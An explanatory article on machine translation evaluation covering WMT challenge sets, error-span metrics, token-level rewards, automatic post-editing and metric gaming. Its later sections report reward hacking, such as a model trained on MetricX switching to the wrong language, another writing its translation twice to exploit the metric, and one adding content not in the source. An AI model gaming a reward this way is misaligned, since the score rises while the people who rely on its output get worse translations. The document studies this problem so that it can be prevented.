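*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* gives an early sign of which translations such metrics rank highly. In every language pair that included human corrections of machine output, FACET ranked them first or second. It ranked translations that people wrote from scratch 13th on average. In both Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, the corrected translation came first and the one written from scratch came 15th. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the metric may penalise freer wording, as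 WMT's raters seem to have done with the paraphrased Human-P translation in 2020. Only the human scores can show which explanation is right, and the FACET paper predates them.

According to the conference programme on Machine Translate, the organisers' paper on these tasks is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This suggests that small models with public weights did well against larger commercial ones.

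### Challenge sets

A rare failure may appear too few times in an ordinary test set to affect a metric's average. WMT therefore invites researchers, called "breakers", to build challenge sets of translations that metrics are likely to score wrongly. The breakers submit their examples, the metric developers score them, and the breakers analyse the results. Lavie and colleagues describe four sets from 2025.

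CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Its creators used language models to vary the length of the irrelevant part and how closely it related to the topic. MetricX and COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, often gave these translations high scores.

GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias in 33 language pairs. Each source text mentions a person's occupation without specifying gender, and its two translations differ only in whether the person is a man or a woman. A fair metric should score both about the same. All the metrics tested showed a statistically significant difference. On a normalised scale, it ranged from under 4% for some metrics to over 100% for UvA-MT. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, though often not for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

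SSA-MTE covers 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a rank correlation with human scores below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa correlations fell to about 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, did about as well as chrF. On the fourth set, MSLC25, some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty translations.

A challenge set can show that a failure exists but not how often it would occur in normal use. In WMT's main 2025 data, output in the wrong language, dialect or script was a common failure. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could pick out translations that the first annotator had scored below 10. For English–Serbian, the second annotator's F1 was 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, the best metric. For Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 98% for the annotator and 84% for the best metrics. Even 84% is unimpressive, because Sentinel-src reached 76%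 without using the translations. So many translations were bad that flagging all of them would also score about 76%.

### Errors in translated benchmarks

Developers often test language models in other languages by machine-translating English questions. A translation error can make a question unanswerable. In one maths problem, the Slovene translation changed feet to metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

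*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether metrics could find such errors. Professional linguists marked errors in 225 DeepL translations of test items, 25 in each of nine languages. The table compares five automatic systems with those marks.

| System | Span F1 | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
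| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Span F1 here counts a match when the overlap covers at least 80% of the shorter span. This rule has the weakness Perrella and colleagues identified, because a mark covering a whole sentence would match any error inside it. But GPT-5.2 also leads clearly on character F1, so its first place doesn't depend on that rule. Only one linguist worked on each language, so the study can't show how close 0.48 is to human agreement.

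Many of the error spans that the models got wrong were nearly right. Thellmann and colleagues also used 1,407 translations that each had one known error, adapted from an earlier challenge set. On accuracy errors, Mistral-Large's F1 was 0.34 when its span had to match exactly and 0.60 when the span could include up to three extra tokens on each side.

They then checked the marks against whether eight language models answered the translated questions correctly, rather than against human marks. Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on translations with at least one marked error, after controlling for whether a model had solved the English original and for differences between languages, tests and models. The models' ranking hardly changed. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that the marked translations have real problems.

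The drop was about the same size whether GPT-5.2 or LLaMA-4 did the marking, although LLaMA-4 agreed far less with the linguists, so the drop doesn't show that the marks are in the right places. The analysis used only whether a mark was present, so a metric could do well on it by detecting that something was wrong without locating the error.

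## Using error spans to train a translation system

A developer can improve a translation system by using the errors that a metric or an annotator has marked in its output. Ordinary training (supervised fine-tuning) makes human translations more probable but never shows the system what is wrong with its own output. In reinforcement learning, the system translates a text, a metric or a person gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring output more likely.

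### The credit problem

A translation system writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement-learning method, samples a translation and adjusts the system to increase:

R × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

R is the reward for the whole translation, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the system gave its n tokens. Because R multiplies every term, one wrong word lowers the reward for all the correct words around it. The system can find out which word was at fault only by sampling many translations and comparing their rewards. If each token has its own reward, the quantity becomes:

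R₁ ln p₁ + R₂ ln p₂ + … + Rₙ ln pₙ

Sentence-level rewards are still common. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO, a popular method that samples several translations of the same source. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the result to every token in that translation.

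### Rewards for an eight-token translation

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) bases token rewards on xCOMET, which labels each token with a severity. The reward is 8 for a correct token, 4 for a token in a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical error. The translation system may split words into tokens differently from xCOMET, so all tokens in a word get the same reward.

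In a shorter version of the filter sentence, "Switch it on before you changes the filter", "on" is a major error and "changes" is a minor one. If each word is a token, the six correct tokens get a reward of 8 each, "on" gets 2 and "changes" gets 4. The rewards add up to 6 × 8 + 2 + 4 = 54, so a sentence-level reward that averages them over the eight tokens is 54 / 8 = 6.75.

All these rewards are positive, so the formulas above would make even "on" more probable. Training methods usually avoid this by subtracting the reward they expected. Suppose the expected reward is 7 per token:

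| Token | Sentence-level reward | After subtracting 7 | Token-level reward | After subtracting 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | 6.75 | −0.25 | 2 | −5 |
| "changes" | 6.75 | −0.25 | 4 | −3 |
| Each of the other six | 6.75 | −0.25 | 8 | +1 |
| **Total** | **54** | **−2** | **54** | **−2** |

Both rewards have the same total, but the sentence-level reward makes all eight tokens slightly less probable, including the six correct ones. The token-level reward makes the two incorrect tokens less probable and the other six more probable.

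Ramos and colleagues mainly used PPO, which also limits how far one update can change a probability. PPO estimates the expected reward separately at each position and accounts for later rewards, so its actual numbers would be less tidy.

### Token rewards against sentence rewards

The study tested three models: NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and two language models, Tower (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). NLLB translated English to and from German and French, and the language models translated from English into German. Reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning.

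Two sentence-level versions used xCOMET. One used the metric's ordinary score, and the other averaged the severities of its error marks. The second version and the token rewards use the same marks, so comparing them holds the quality of the metric constant. The table gives scores from COMET-22, a different metric, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and test set | Fine-tuning only | Sentence reward, xCOMET score | Sentence reward, averaged marks | Token rewards |
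|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German, WMT 2018 | 87.18 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German–English, WMT 2018 | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English–French, TED talks | 86.01 | 86.03 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French–English, TED talks | 88.22 | 88.30 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English–German, WMT 2024 | 65.20 | 65.50 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English–German, WMT 2024 | 72.18 | 72.73 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
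| Gemma 2, English–German, WMT 2024 | 69.86 | 70.82 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token rewards came first in every row, but most of the gains are small. On WMT 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems had to differ by 1.7 COMET-22 points for an 80% chance that human scores would also differ significantly. Only Tower's gain is that large. The threshold comes from other systems and mostly other languages, so it is a rough guide.

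Results on the other metrics were mostly similar, with some exceptions. On French–English, token rewards gave a lower xCOMET score than sentence rewards (95.27 against 95.53), although the system was trained on xCOMET. On English–French, BLEU rose by 0.8 points but chrF fell from 67.6 to 60.1. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on tokens may have reduced character-level accuracy. But a fall that steep is hard to reconcile with a higher BLEU score, and nothing similar happened on the German data, so the chrF figures may contain an error.

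The training method also mattered. On English–French, token rewards beat averaged marks by 1.09 points with PPO but by only 0.17 with REINFORCE.

Token rewards from a large metric are slow to compute. xCOMET took roughly 300 to 400 times as long per token as BLEU. Tower scored 74.66 with token rewards from xCOMET and 72.22 with those from BLEU, so finer rewards helped little when the metric was poor.

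### Choosing a reward for each severity

Ramos and colleagues tried five ways of turning severities into rewards on the English–French data. Fine-tuning alone scored 86.01 there.

| Mapping | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| MQM penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
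| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |

Four of the five mappings, including the standard MQM weights, did slightly or much worse than no reinforcement learning. Knowing where the errors were was therefore not enough to improve the system, and part of the reported gain may come from searching for a mapping that worked.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their mapping to its gradual steps, but that can't be the full explanation because the reversed version has steps of the same sizes. The reversed version gives only negative rewards, and its smallest step is between correct tokens and minor errors, where the original mapping has its largest. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

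### Human judgments and training stability

Two professional translators scored 200 English–German translations from WMT 2018 from 0 to 100. The table includes CPO, a method that trains on pairwise preferences, in this case from xCOMET.

| Version of NLLB | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 66.8 | 57.6 |
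| Token-level rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Token rewards led by 1.09 points on COMET-22, but the translators saw no advantage, giving token rewards an average of 61.5 and the sentence reward 62.2. Both versions beat CPO, so we can infer little about the value of error spans from CPO's poor result.

The second evaluation used Tower's translations of WMT 2024 texts, with 50 from each of four ranges of source length. With token rewards, the translations averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than with the sentence reward, and the lead was larger on longer texts. This is consistent with the credit problem, since a single score gives less information about each word in a long text. However, the sentence-level version in both human evaluations used xCOMET's ordinary score, so the two versions differed in the kind of xCOMET output they used as well as in how finely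 training applied it.

Ramos and colleagues also report that training was more stable with token rewards, based on a steadier rise in the average reward. They caution that the two reward scales are not directly comparable. A steadily rising reward is also weaker evidence than better translations, since a system can raise its reward without translating better. The study appeared in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

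### Learning from marks made by people

Before metrics could mark errors, *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) trained a system on marks made by people. Ten students, mostly of translation or interpreting, worked on English–German translations of TED talks. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for a third 100.

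Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. Students also corrected much more than they marked. They left 26% of sentences unmarked but only 0.3% uncorrected, and some of their corrections replaced wording that was already fine. Marks could not show missing words or where a misplaced word belonged, and token rewards have the same limitation.

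Students agreed with each other less when marking errors than when correcting them. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on the share of words marked or changed in each sentence, was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting.

To train on corrections, Kreutzer and colleagues used each corrected sentence as a reference translation. To train on marks, they used the token-level formula above, with a reward of 0.5 for each unmarked word and −0.5 for each marked one. They had about 1,000 corrected sentences and about 1,000 marked ones. In the table, TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. METEOR also compares the output with a reference.

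| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks, reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Producing a fifth of the corrections takes about as much work as producing all the marks, so comparing those two rows holds annotation effort constant. Training on the marks gave better TER and BLEU scores and an equal METEOR score. When Kreutzer and colleagues varied the amount of data, marking became more efficient after about five and a half hours of annotation. In their measurements, marking took a fifth of the time that correcting did, although they conclude that it takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort.

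The fifth row uses the same annotations without their positions, to test whether the position of the marks mattered. Keeping the positions helped slightly, improving TER by 0.2 points, BLEU by 0.1 and METEOR by 0.4. Even random marks produced over a third of the improvement in TER, so some of the gain must come from something other than the students' judgments, perhaps from extra training on the vocabulary of the talks.

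Three bilingual raters then compared the new translations with the original system's. They preferred the version trained on marks in 43% of cases and the original in 36%. For the version trained on all the corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%. So a corrected sentence may still improve the system more than a marked one, though corrections cost five times as much.

### Newer sources of finer rewards

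WMT's MQM annotations are a much larger source of human-marked errors. Researchers had mostly used them to build metrics, but in *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune translation models on them directly. Their method, Training with Annotations, needs no metric during training, so it avoids a metric's mistakes, though it can still learn the annotators' mistakes. It learns from a fixed collection of translations, whereas a metric can mark errors in each new translation the system produces.

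Other researchers get finer rewards without error marks. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) proposes reward models that score individual tokens. *PAMT* (2026) divides the model's response into steps and rewards each step for making the reference translation easier to predict. It shares each step's reward equally among the step's tokens. More rewards are not always better. Outside translation, *Text2Grad* (2025) found that labelling most tokens worked much worse than labelling selected spans.

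### Correcting a translation from its marks

Error spans can also improve a translation without retraining the system that produced it. A second model receives the source, the draft and the error spans, and revises the draft.

Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, tested whether marking errors helps a language model correct a translation. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models 1,000 flawed translations in each of three language pairs. The prompt asked for an improvement, either with no further information, with a quality score, or with a description of the error's position, type and severity.

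With ten worked examples in the prompt, the kind of feedback made little difference. Marks from xCOMET worked about as well as human ones, although the two had matching spans in only 24 to 42 of 200 translations, depending on the language pair. The model evidently made little use of where the marks were. Fine-tuning changed this, as COMET scores for the 7-billion-parameter model show:

| | Draft | Prompted with ten examples | Fine-tuned without marks | Fine-tuned with marks |
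|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| English–German | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| English–Russian | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Error marks clearly helped the fine-tuned model, but for English–German it scored no higher on COMET than the prompted model. The test conditions were also favourable, because the fine-tuned model received human marks and every draft contained a known error. A deployed system would usually have only a metric's marks. When Ki and Carpuat prompted the models to improve 200 error-free translations, the scores fell slightly. This over-editing was least likely with the larger model and with prompts that gave detailed feedback.

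The fine-tuned model also changed unmarked words. Human raters generally found its translations better and more natural, but some who checked the Russian translations reported that nuances of the source were lost.

### The WMT 2025 correction task

In 2025, WMT tested correction on 6,000 translations from English into six languages. Lavie and colleagues gave participants quality scores and error spans, and asked them to improve the translations with as few changes as possible. They measured improvement with COMETKiwi, which scores translations from 0 to 1.

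| System | Method | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI, first entry | Used the quality score to pick a language model, which retranslated the source | +0.020 |
| Phrase, first entry | Reasoned about corrections and improved fluency; ignored the quality information | +0.003 |
| Baseline | Edited the draft using quality information from xCOMET | 0.000 |
| Baseline | Retranslated the source without seeing the draft | 0.000 |
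| Pacifico | Explained the marked errors, then corrected them | −0.006 |
| Phrase, third entry | Corrected only errors; ignored the quality information | −0.006 |
| Phrase, second entry | Improved fluency; ignored the quality information | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI, second entry | Blanked out the marked words and filled the gaps | −0.011 |

The winner in effect wrote new translations instead of making minimal edits. Lavie and colleagues also divided each system's improvement by its number of edits per word, and those figures imply that the winner made about 125 edits per 100 words. The fill-in-the-blank entry also made more than one edit per word, so it can't have changed only the blanks. Pacifico and Phrase's third entry both made fewer edits, very roughly 20 to 40 per 100 words, and both lowered the average score.

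Even the winning margin may be too small for people to notice. Two systems had to differ by 0.048 on COMETKiwi to have an 80% chance of differing significantly in human scores, by the same estimate that gave 1.7 points for COMET-22.

The results were poor partly because most of the drafts were already good. Icelandic had weaker drafts and showed the largest gains, including 0.032 for Phrase's first entry, which didn't use the error marks. Wrong marks probably also hurt the systems that relied on them. In the separate error-marking task, xCOMET's smaller version had a precision of only 14% to 23% in these six language pairs, so an editor who trusted it would often rewrite text that annotators had accepted. Wrong marks can partly average out in training, but not when an editor acts on each one.

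The task did not isolate the value of the marks. Both baselines used Gemma 3, but one received the draft and the marks while the other received neither. A third baseline that received the draft but not the marks would have separated the effect of the marks from that of the draft. No entry used human marks, which would have shown how much of the difficulty came from the metric.

*Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a correction system that instructs the editing model to change only the flagged errors, in order of severity, and to return the draft unchanged if there are none. This addresses over-editing but makes the result depend heavily on the error marks. For *North Small Translate* (2026), the company Cohere trained a translation model to repair drafts, using examples that a stronger language model had corrected. It kept an example only if a version of GEMBA that gives ESA-style scores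 rated the correction higher than the draft. A filter like this removes many harmful edits but keeps any that the metric wrongly prefers.

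## What happens when systems are optimised against a metric

Every metric overrates some bad translations. This does limited harm in ordinary evaluation, because nothing steers the translation system towards those outputs. But a developer who uses the metric to choose translations or train the system favours whatever scores highest, including the bad translations that the metric overrates. The result is metric gaming, a rise in the score without a matching rise in quality, which can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat.

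### Choosing among candidates

A translation system can produce many translations of the same text. Reranking is one of two common ways to choose between them with a metric. A quality-estimation metric scores each candidate against the source, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. A new text has no reference, so the other candidates take its place:

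value of a candidate = its average score with each of the other candidates as the reference

MBR decoding picks the candidate with the highest value, on the theory that a translation similar to most of the system's other candidates is probably safe. With 128 candidates, reranking requires 128 scores, while MBR decoding requires over 16,000.

Neither method changes the translation system. Reinforcement learning does, so it can build a metric's mistakes into the system.

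Suppose a German timetable lists a ferry departure at 7.15, and a system produces three translations. The metric used for MBR decoding scores wording accurately but does not detect differences between numbers.

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The ferry leaves at 7.15." | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: "The ferry will depart at 7.15." | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | 0.85 |
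| C: "The ferry departs at 7.50." | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |

C wins because its wording is close to that of both A and B, but a passenger who relies on it misses the ferry. If the metric deducted 0.30 whenever two translations gave different numbers, C would lose, because its average would fall to 0.60 and the averages of A and B to 0.70.

The other two methods fail in the same way. If a quality-estimation metric with this blind spot scored the candidates 0.86, 0.88 and 0.93, reranking would choose C. Reinforcement learning with GRPO would compare each score with the average of 0.89, making C more probable and the two correct translations less probable.

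Generating more candidates can make the problem worse. Suppose 0.5% of a system's translations contain an error that the metric always overrates. With 128 candidates, there is a 47% chance that at least one contains the error, and reranking will then choose a faulty one. MBR decoding gives some protection against rare errors, because the winner has to resemble the other candidates, but it doesn't protect against an error that many candidates share.

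### Early cases

Decoding that optimises a metric favours translations the metric overrates, so researchers can use it to find the metric's mistakes. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich did this in 2022 with MBR decoding between English and German. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that training it on additional synthetic examples did not fully fix the problem.

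A second case involved BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Yan and others, which found that systems optimised for BLEURT could produce absurd translations with high scores. Some were stock sentences that scored well almost regardless of the text being translated.

### Gains that human raters did not confirm

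Developers who knew of the problem often optimised with one metric and evaluated with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether that was enough. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations for each segment in 14 language pairs and used many metrics to choose among them. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and uses no metric. In the table, MetricX-QE is the reference-free version of MetricX, and lower MetricX scores are better.

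| Method | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMETKiwi-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 18.1 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 17.6 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 18.5 |
| Reranking with COMETKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 19.9 |

Each method improved the scores from all three learned metrics, including those it had not used, and only BLEU fell. A developer who decoded with MetricX and checked the result with xCOMET would have concluded that the translations were better.

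Human raters then marked MQM errors in 400 segments in each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every version of a segment. Choosing translations with a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, and MBR decoding with MetricX was significantly worse than greedy decoding for Chinese–English. The next table averages the human penalties over four types of text for English–German and three for Chinese–English, giving each type equal weight. The last row shows a mixture of metrics, which ranks the candidates by each metric and chooses the one with the best average rank.

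| Method | English–German | Chinese–English | Text types with a lower penalty than greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.62 | 2.51 | n/a |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.83 | 3.14 | 3 of 7 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2 of 7 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 3.17 | 2.98 | 1 of 7 |
| Reranking with COMETKiwi-XXL | 3.38 | 3.00 | 0 of 7 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 3 of 7 |
| Mixture of metrics | 2.22 | 2.51 | 5 of 7 |

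Few of the differences on individual text types were statistically significant, and only one rater scored each translation. The types of error are more informative. On Chinese–English user reviews, decoding with MetricX made the translations more fluent (the fluency penalty fell from 0.51 to 0.22) but less faithful to the source (the accuracy penalty rose from 1.23 to 2.36).

In one review, a seller tells a customer that an order hasn't been sent but can go out that afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the item was not yet in stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. MetricX gave it the best score of all the translations compared, and xCOMET gave it a perfect 1.000. COMETKiwi and COMET-22 scored it lower than the translation from greedy decoding, which had no accuracy errors.

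Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR output to greedy output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems gained enough fluency from MBR decoding to outweigh the loss of accuracy, whereas recent language models are already fluent. This explanation fits the user reviews, but the researchers did not test it on an older system.

### Interference between metrics

Pombal and colleagues studied the same effect, which they call metric interference, in Unbabel's Tower-v2 model. They generated 20 candidates for each segment of the WMT 2023 English–Chinese test set.

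| Method | COMET-22 | BLEURT | xCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 39.14 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 44.34 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT seem to act as checks on each other only for English–Chinese, where each scored the translations chosen using the other slightly below those from greedy decoding. In the other three language directions tested, every pair of learned metrics scored MBR decoding as an improvement.

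Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET-22 with chrF, which counts shared character sequences, on single segments. When a larger version of Tower replaced the smaller one, the two metrics agreed on whether the translation had improved or worsened for over 70% of segments. When the change came from MBR decoding with COMET-22, agreement fell to about 63%, and the disagreements mostly favoured COMET-22. So the distortion is concentrated in a minority of segments, and a test-set average hides it.

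Using a metric to select training data can also distort its scores, though less directly. Pombal and colleagues used three quality-estimation metrics to pick 80,000 examples each from a pool of 10 million, and trained a small Gemma model on each selection. The metrics again gave higher scores to the models trained on data selected with them. But this time BLEU also improved, from 21.7 with a random selection to between 23.1 and 26.2. Metrics therefore seem safer for choosing training data than for choosing the final output, although this experiment had no human judges.

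### Why related metrics share blind spots

Learned metrics resemble each other because developers build them from much the same models and data. Developers of most metrics start with a multilingual model pretrained on web text and then train it on WMT's human judgments, so the metrics miss whatever those annotators tended to miss. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores on single segments. Part of that correlation comes from both metrics detecting real quality, and part comes from shared mistakes.

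Many metrics also have the same gaps in their inputs and training data. Most quality-estimation metrics receive the source and the translation but not the name of the target language, so they cannot penalise a good Korean translation when the user asked for Chinese. Their training data is ordinary output from translation systems, which includes few of the odd texts that optimisation can produce.

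### The WMT 2025 rankings

WMT 2024 had a clear case of metric gaming. A version of Tower that used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with the COMET metric ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

The organisers published an automatic ranking the next year in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that it may favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it. To reduce the bias, they averaged five metrics: MetricX, xCOMET, COMETKiwi, and the GEMBA prompt run on both GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A.

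Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in this ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. It had the highest human score of any machine system for only one of those 15 pairs, English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation. Kocmi reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with rewards from xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, and gives this as a possible reason for the difference.

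The most extreme case was English–Egyptian Arabic. The first five numeric columns come from the automatic ranking, with MetricX penalties shown as negative numbers, and the last gives the human score out of 100.

| System | COMETKiwi | MetricX | xCOMET | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | GEMBA, Command A | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | −7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |

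Shy-hunyuan-MT presumably produced Modern Standard Arabic, which annotators rejected. Both versions of GEMBA, whose prompt specifies the target language, correctly scored GPT-4.1's translations higher. But the three trained metrics all scored Shy-hunyuan-MT much higher, and they outweighed the GEMBA scores in the average. The GEMBA version that uses GPT-4.1 may have been biased towards that model's own translations, but the version that uses Command A also scored them higher.

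Optimisation doesn't fully explain the Egyptian Arabic results. ONLINE-B, an online translation service, had a human score of only 1.7 there but still came just ahead of GPT-4.1 in the automatic ranking. The metrics mainly overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT relative to stronger systems. It was not a bad system, and in ten language pairs people ranked it best among those that met WMT's limits on size and training data.

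### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can exploit a metric further, because it can teach a system to produce outputs that were previously rare. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, using the reference-free form of MetricX as the only reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards.

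In one reported example, xCOMET gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task was to translate into Chinese. In another failure, a much smaller model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation, so it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The small model did this in every case, but larger models did not.

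More often, the learned score rises while overlap with the reference falls. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a COMET-type reward alone and saw BLEU drop rapidly. They report that the system was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source.

A falling BLEU score doesn't prove that a system is gaming its training metric. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) describes a system trained on COMET and language-model judges that had lower BLEU scores than systems trained on reference translations. The paper argues that BLEU may undervalue correct paraphrases, and that training on references teaches a system to copy their style. Gaming is also a plausible explanation, and someone would have to read the translations to distinguish the two, because either could lower BLEU.

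Metrics built for a particular task can fail too. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on Chinese–English video subtitles for the company Bilibili. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and the reward model reached 99.5% accuracy. During reinforcement learning, its scores for Qwen's translations kept rising. But separate evaluations by GPT-4o showed Qwen catching up at first, then falling behind again. Qwen had learned to add content that was not in the source. The reward model had been trained only on Qwen's early translations, so its high accuracy did not carry over to the later ones.

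### Judging with an unrelated metric

BLEU and chrF share little with learned metrics, so their scores often show that something has changed, but they are unreliable for deciding which system is better. Pombal and colleagues compared how well metrics rank the WMT 2024 system that used MBR decoding with COMET against each of its rivals. The table gives each metric's soft pairwise accuracy, where random scoring gets about 0.5. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

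| Metric | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, used for decoding | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

chrF did worse than chance against the strong rivals. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX also did not help, since both were slightly less accurate than COMET itself.

Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, learns how COMET scores normally relate to other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric helped to choose. It then predicts the score COMET should have given the optimised system. The gain over plain COMET was negligible against all rivals and small against the strong ones. A version with a different set of metrics and more training data reached 0.866 against all rivals. But Pombal and colleagues tried many versions, so the best result probably overstates what a new user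 would get.

### Mixing metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, a translation that scores well on several of them is less likely to be bad. In the example of the seller, COMETKiwi and COMET-22 gave low scores to the translation that MetricX and xCOMET overrated, and the mixtures chose a different one. Across the six language pairs that people evaluated, the best mixture was significantly better than greedy decoding, which is the best human evidence for any of the remedies. However, the mixture did worse than greedy decoding on Chinese–English news, with a penalty of 3.90 compared with 3.56.

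Combining metrics fails when most of them share a mistake, as happened in the English–Egyptian Arabic ranking. It also fails once developers optimise for those metrics. WMT's organisers had included GEMBA partly to counter systems tuned on trained metrics, but some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward.

In reinforcement learning, mixed rewards usually combine a learned metric with BLEU. Ye and colleagues found that a reward combining COMET and BLEU raised both scores, but this is weak evidence of better translation because the training rewarded both. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) tested several weights for BLEU alongside a learned reward. Its main quality score was 64.48 with the learned reward alone, 67.25 with a BLEU weight of 0.05, and 66.80 with a weight of 0.1. BLEU alone reached 65.49. The paper takes this as a sign that the learned reward captures something BLEU misses.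 The mixtures support that, although BLEU alone also scored higher than the learned reward alone.

### Adding checks for known faults

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX reward. If a language detector finds that the translation is in the wrong language, the reward is −25, the worst MetricX score. Otherwise:

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

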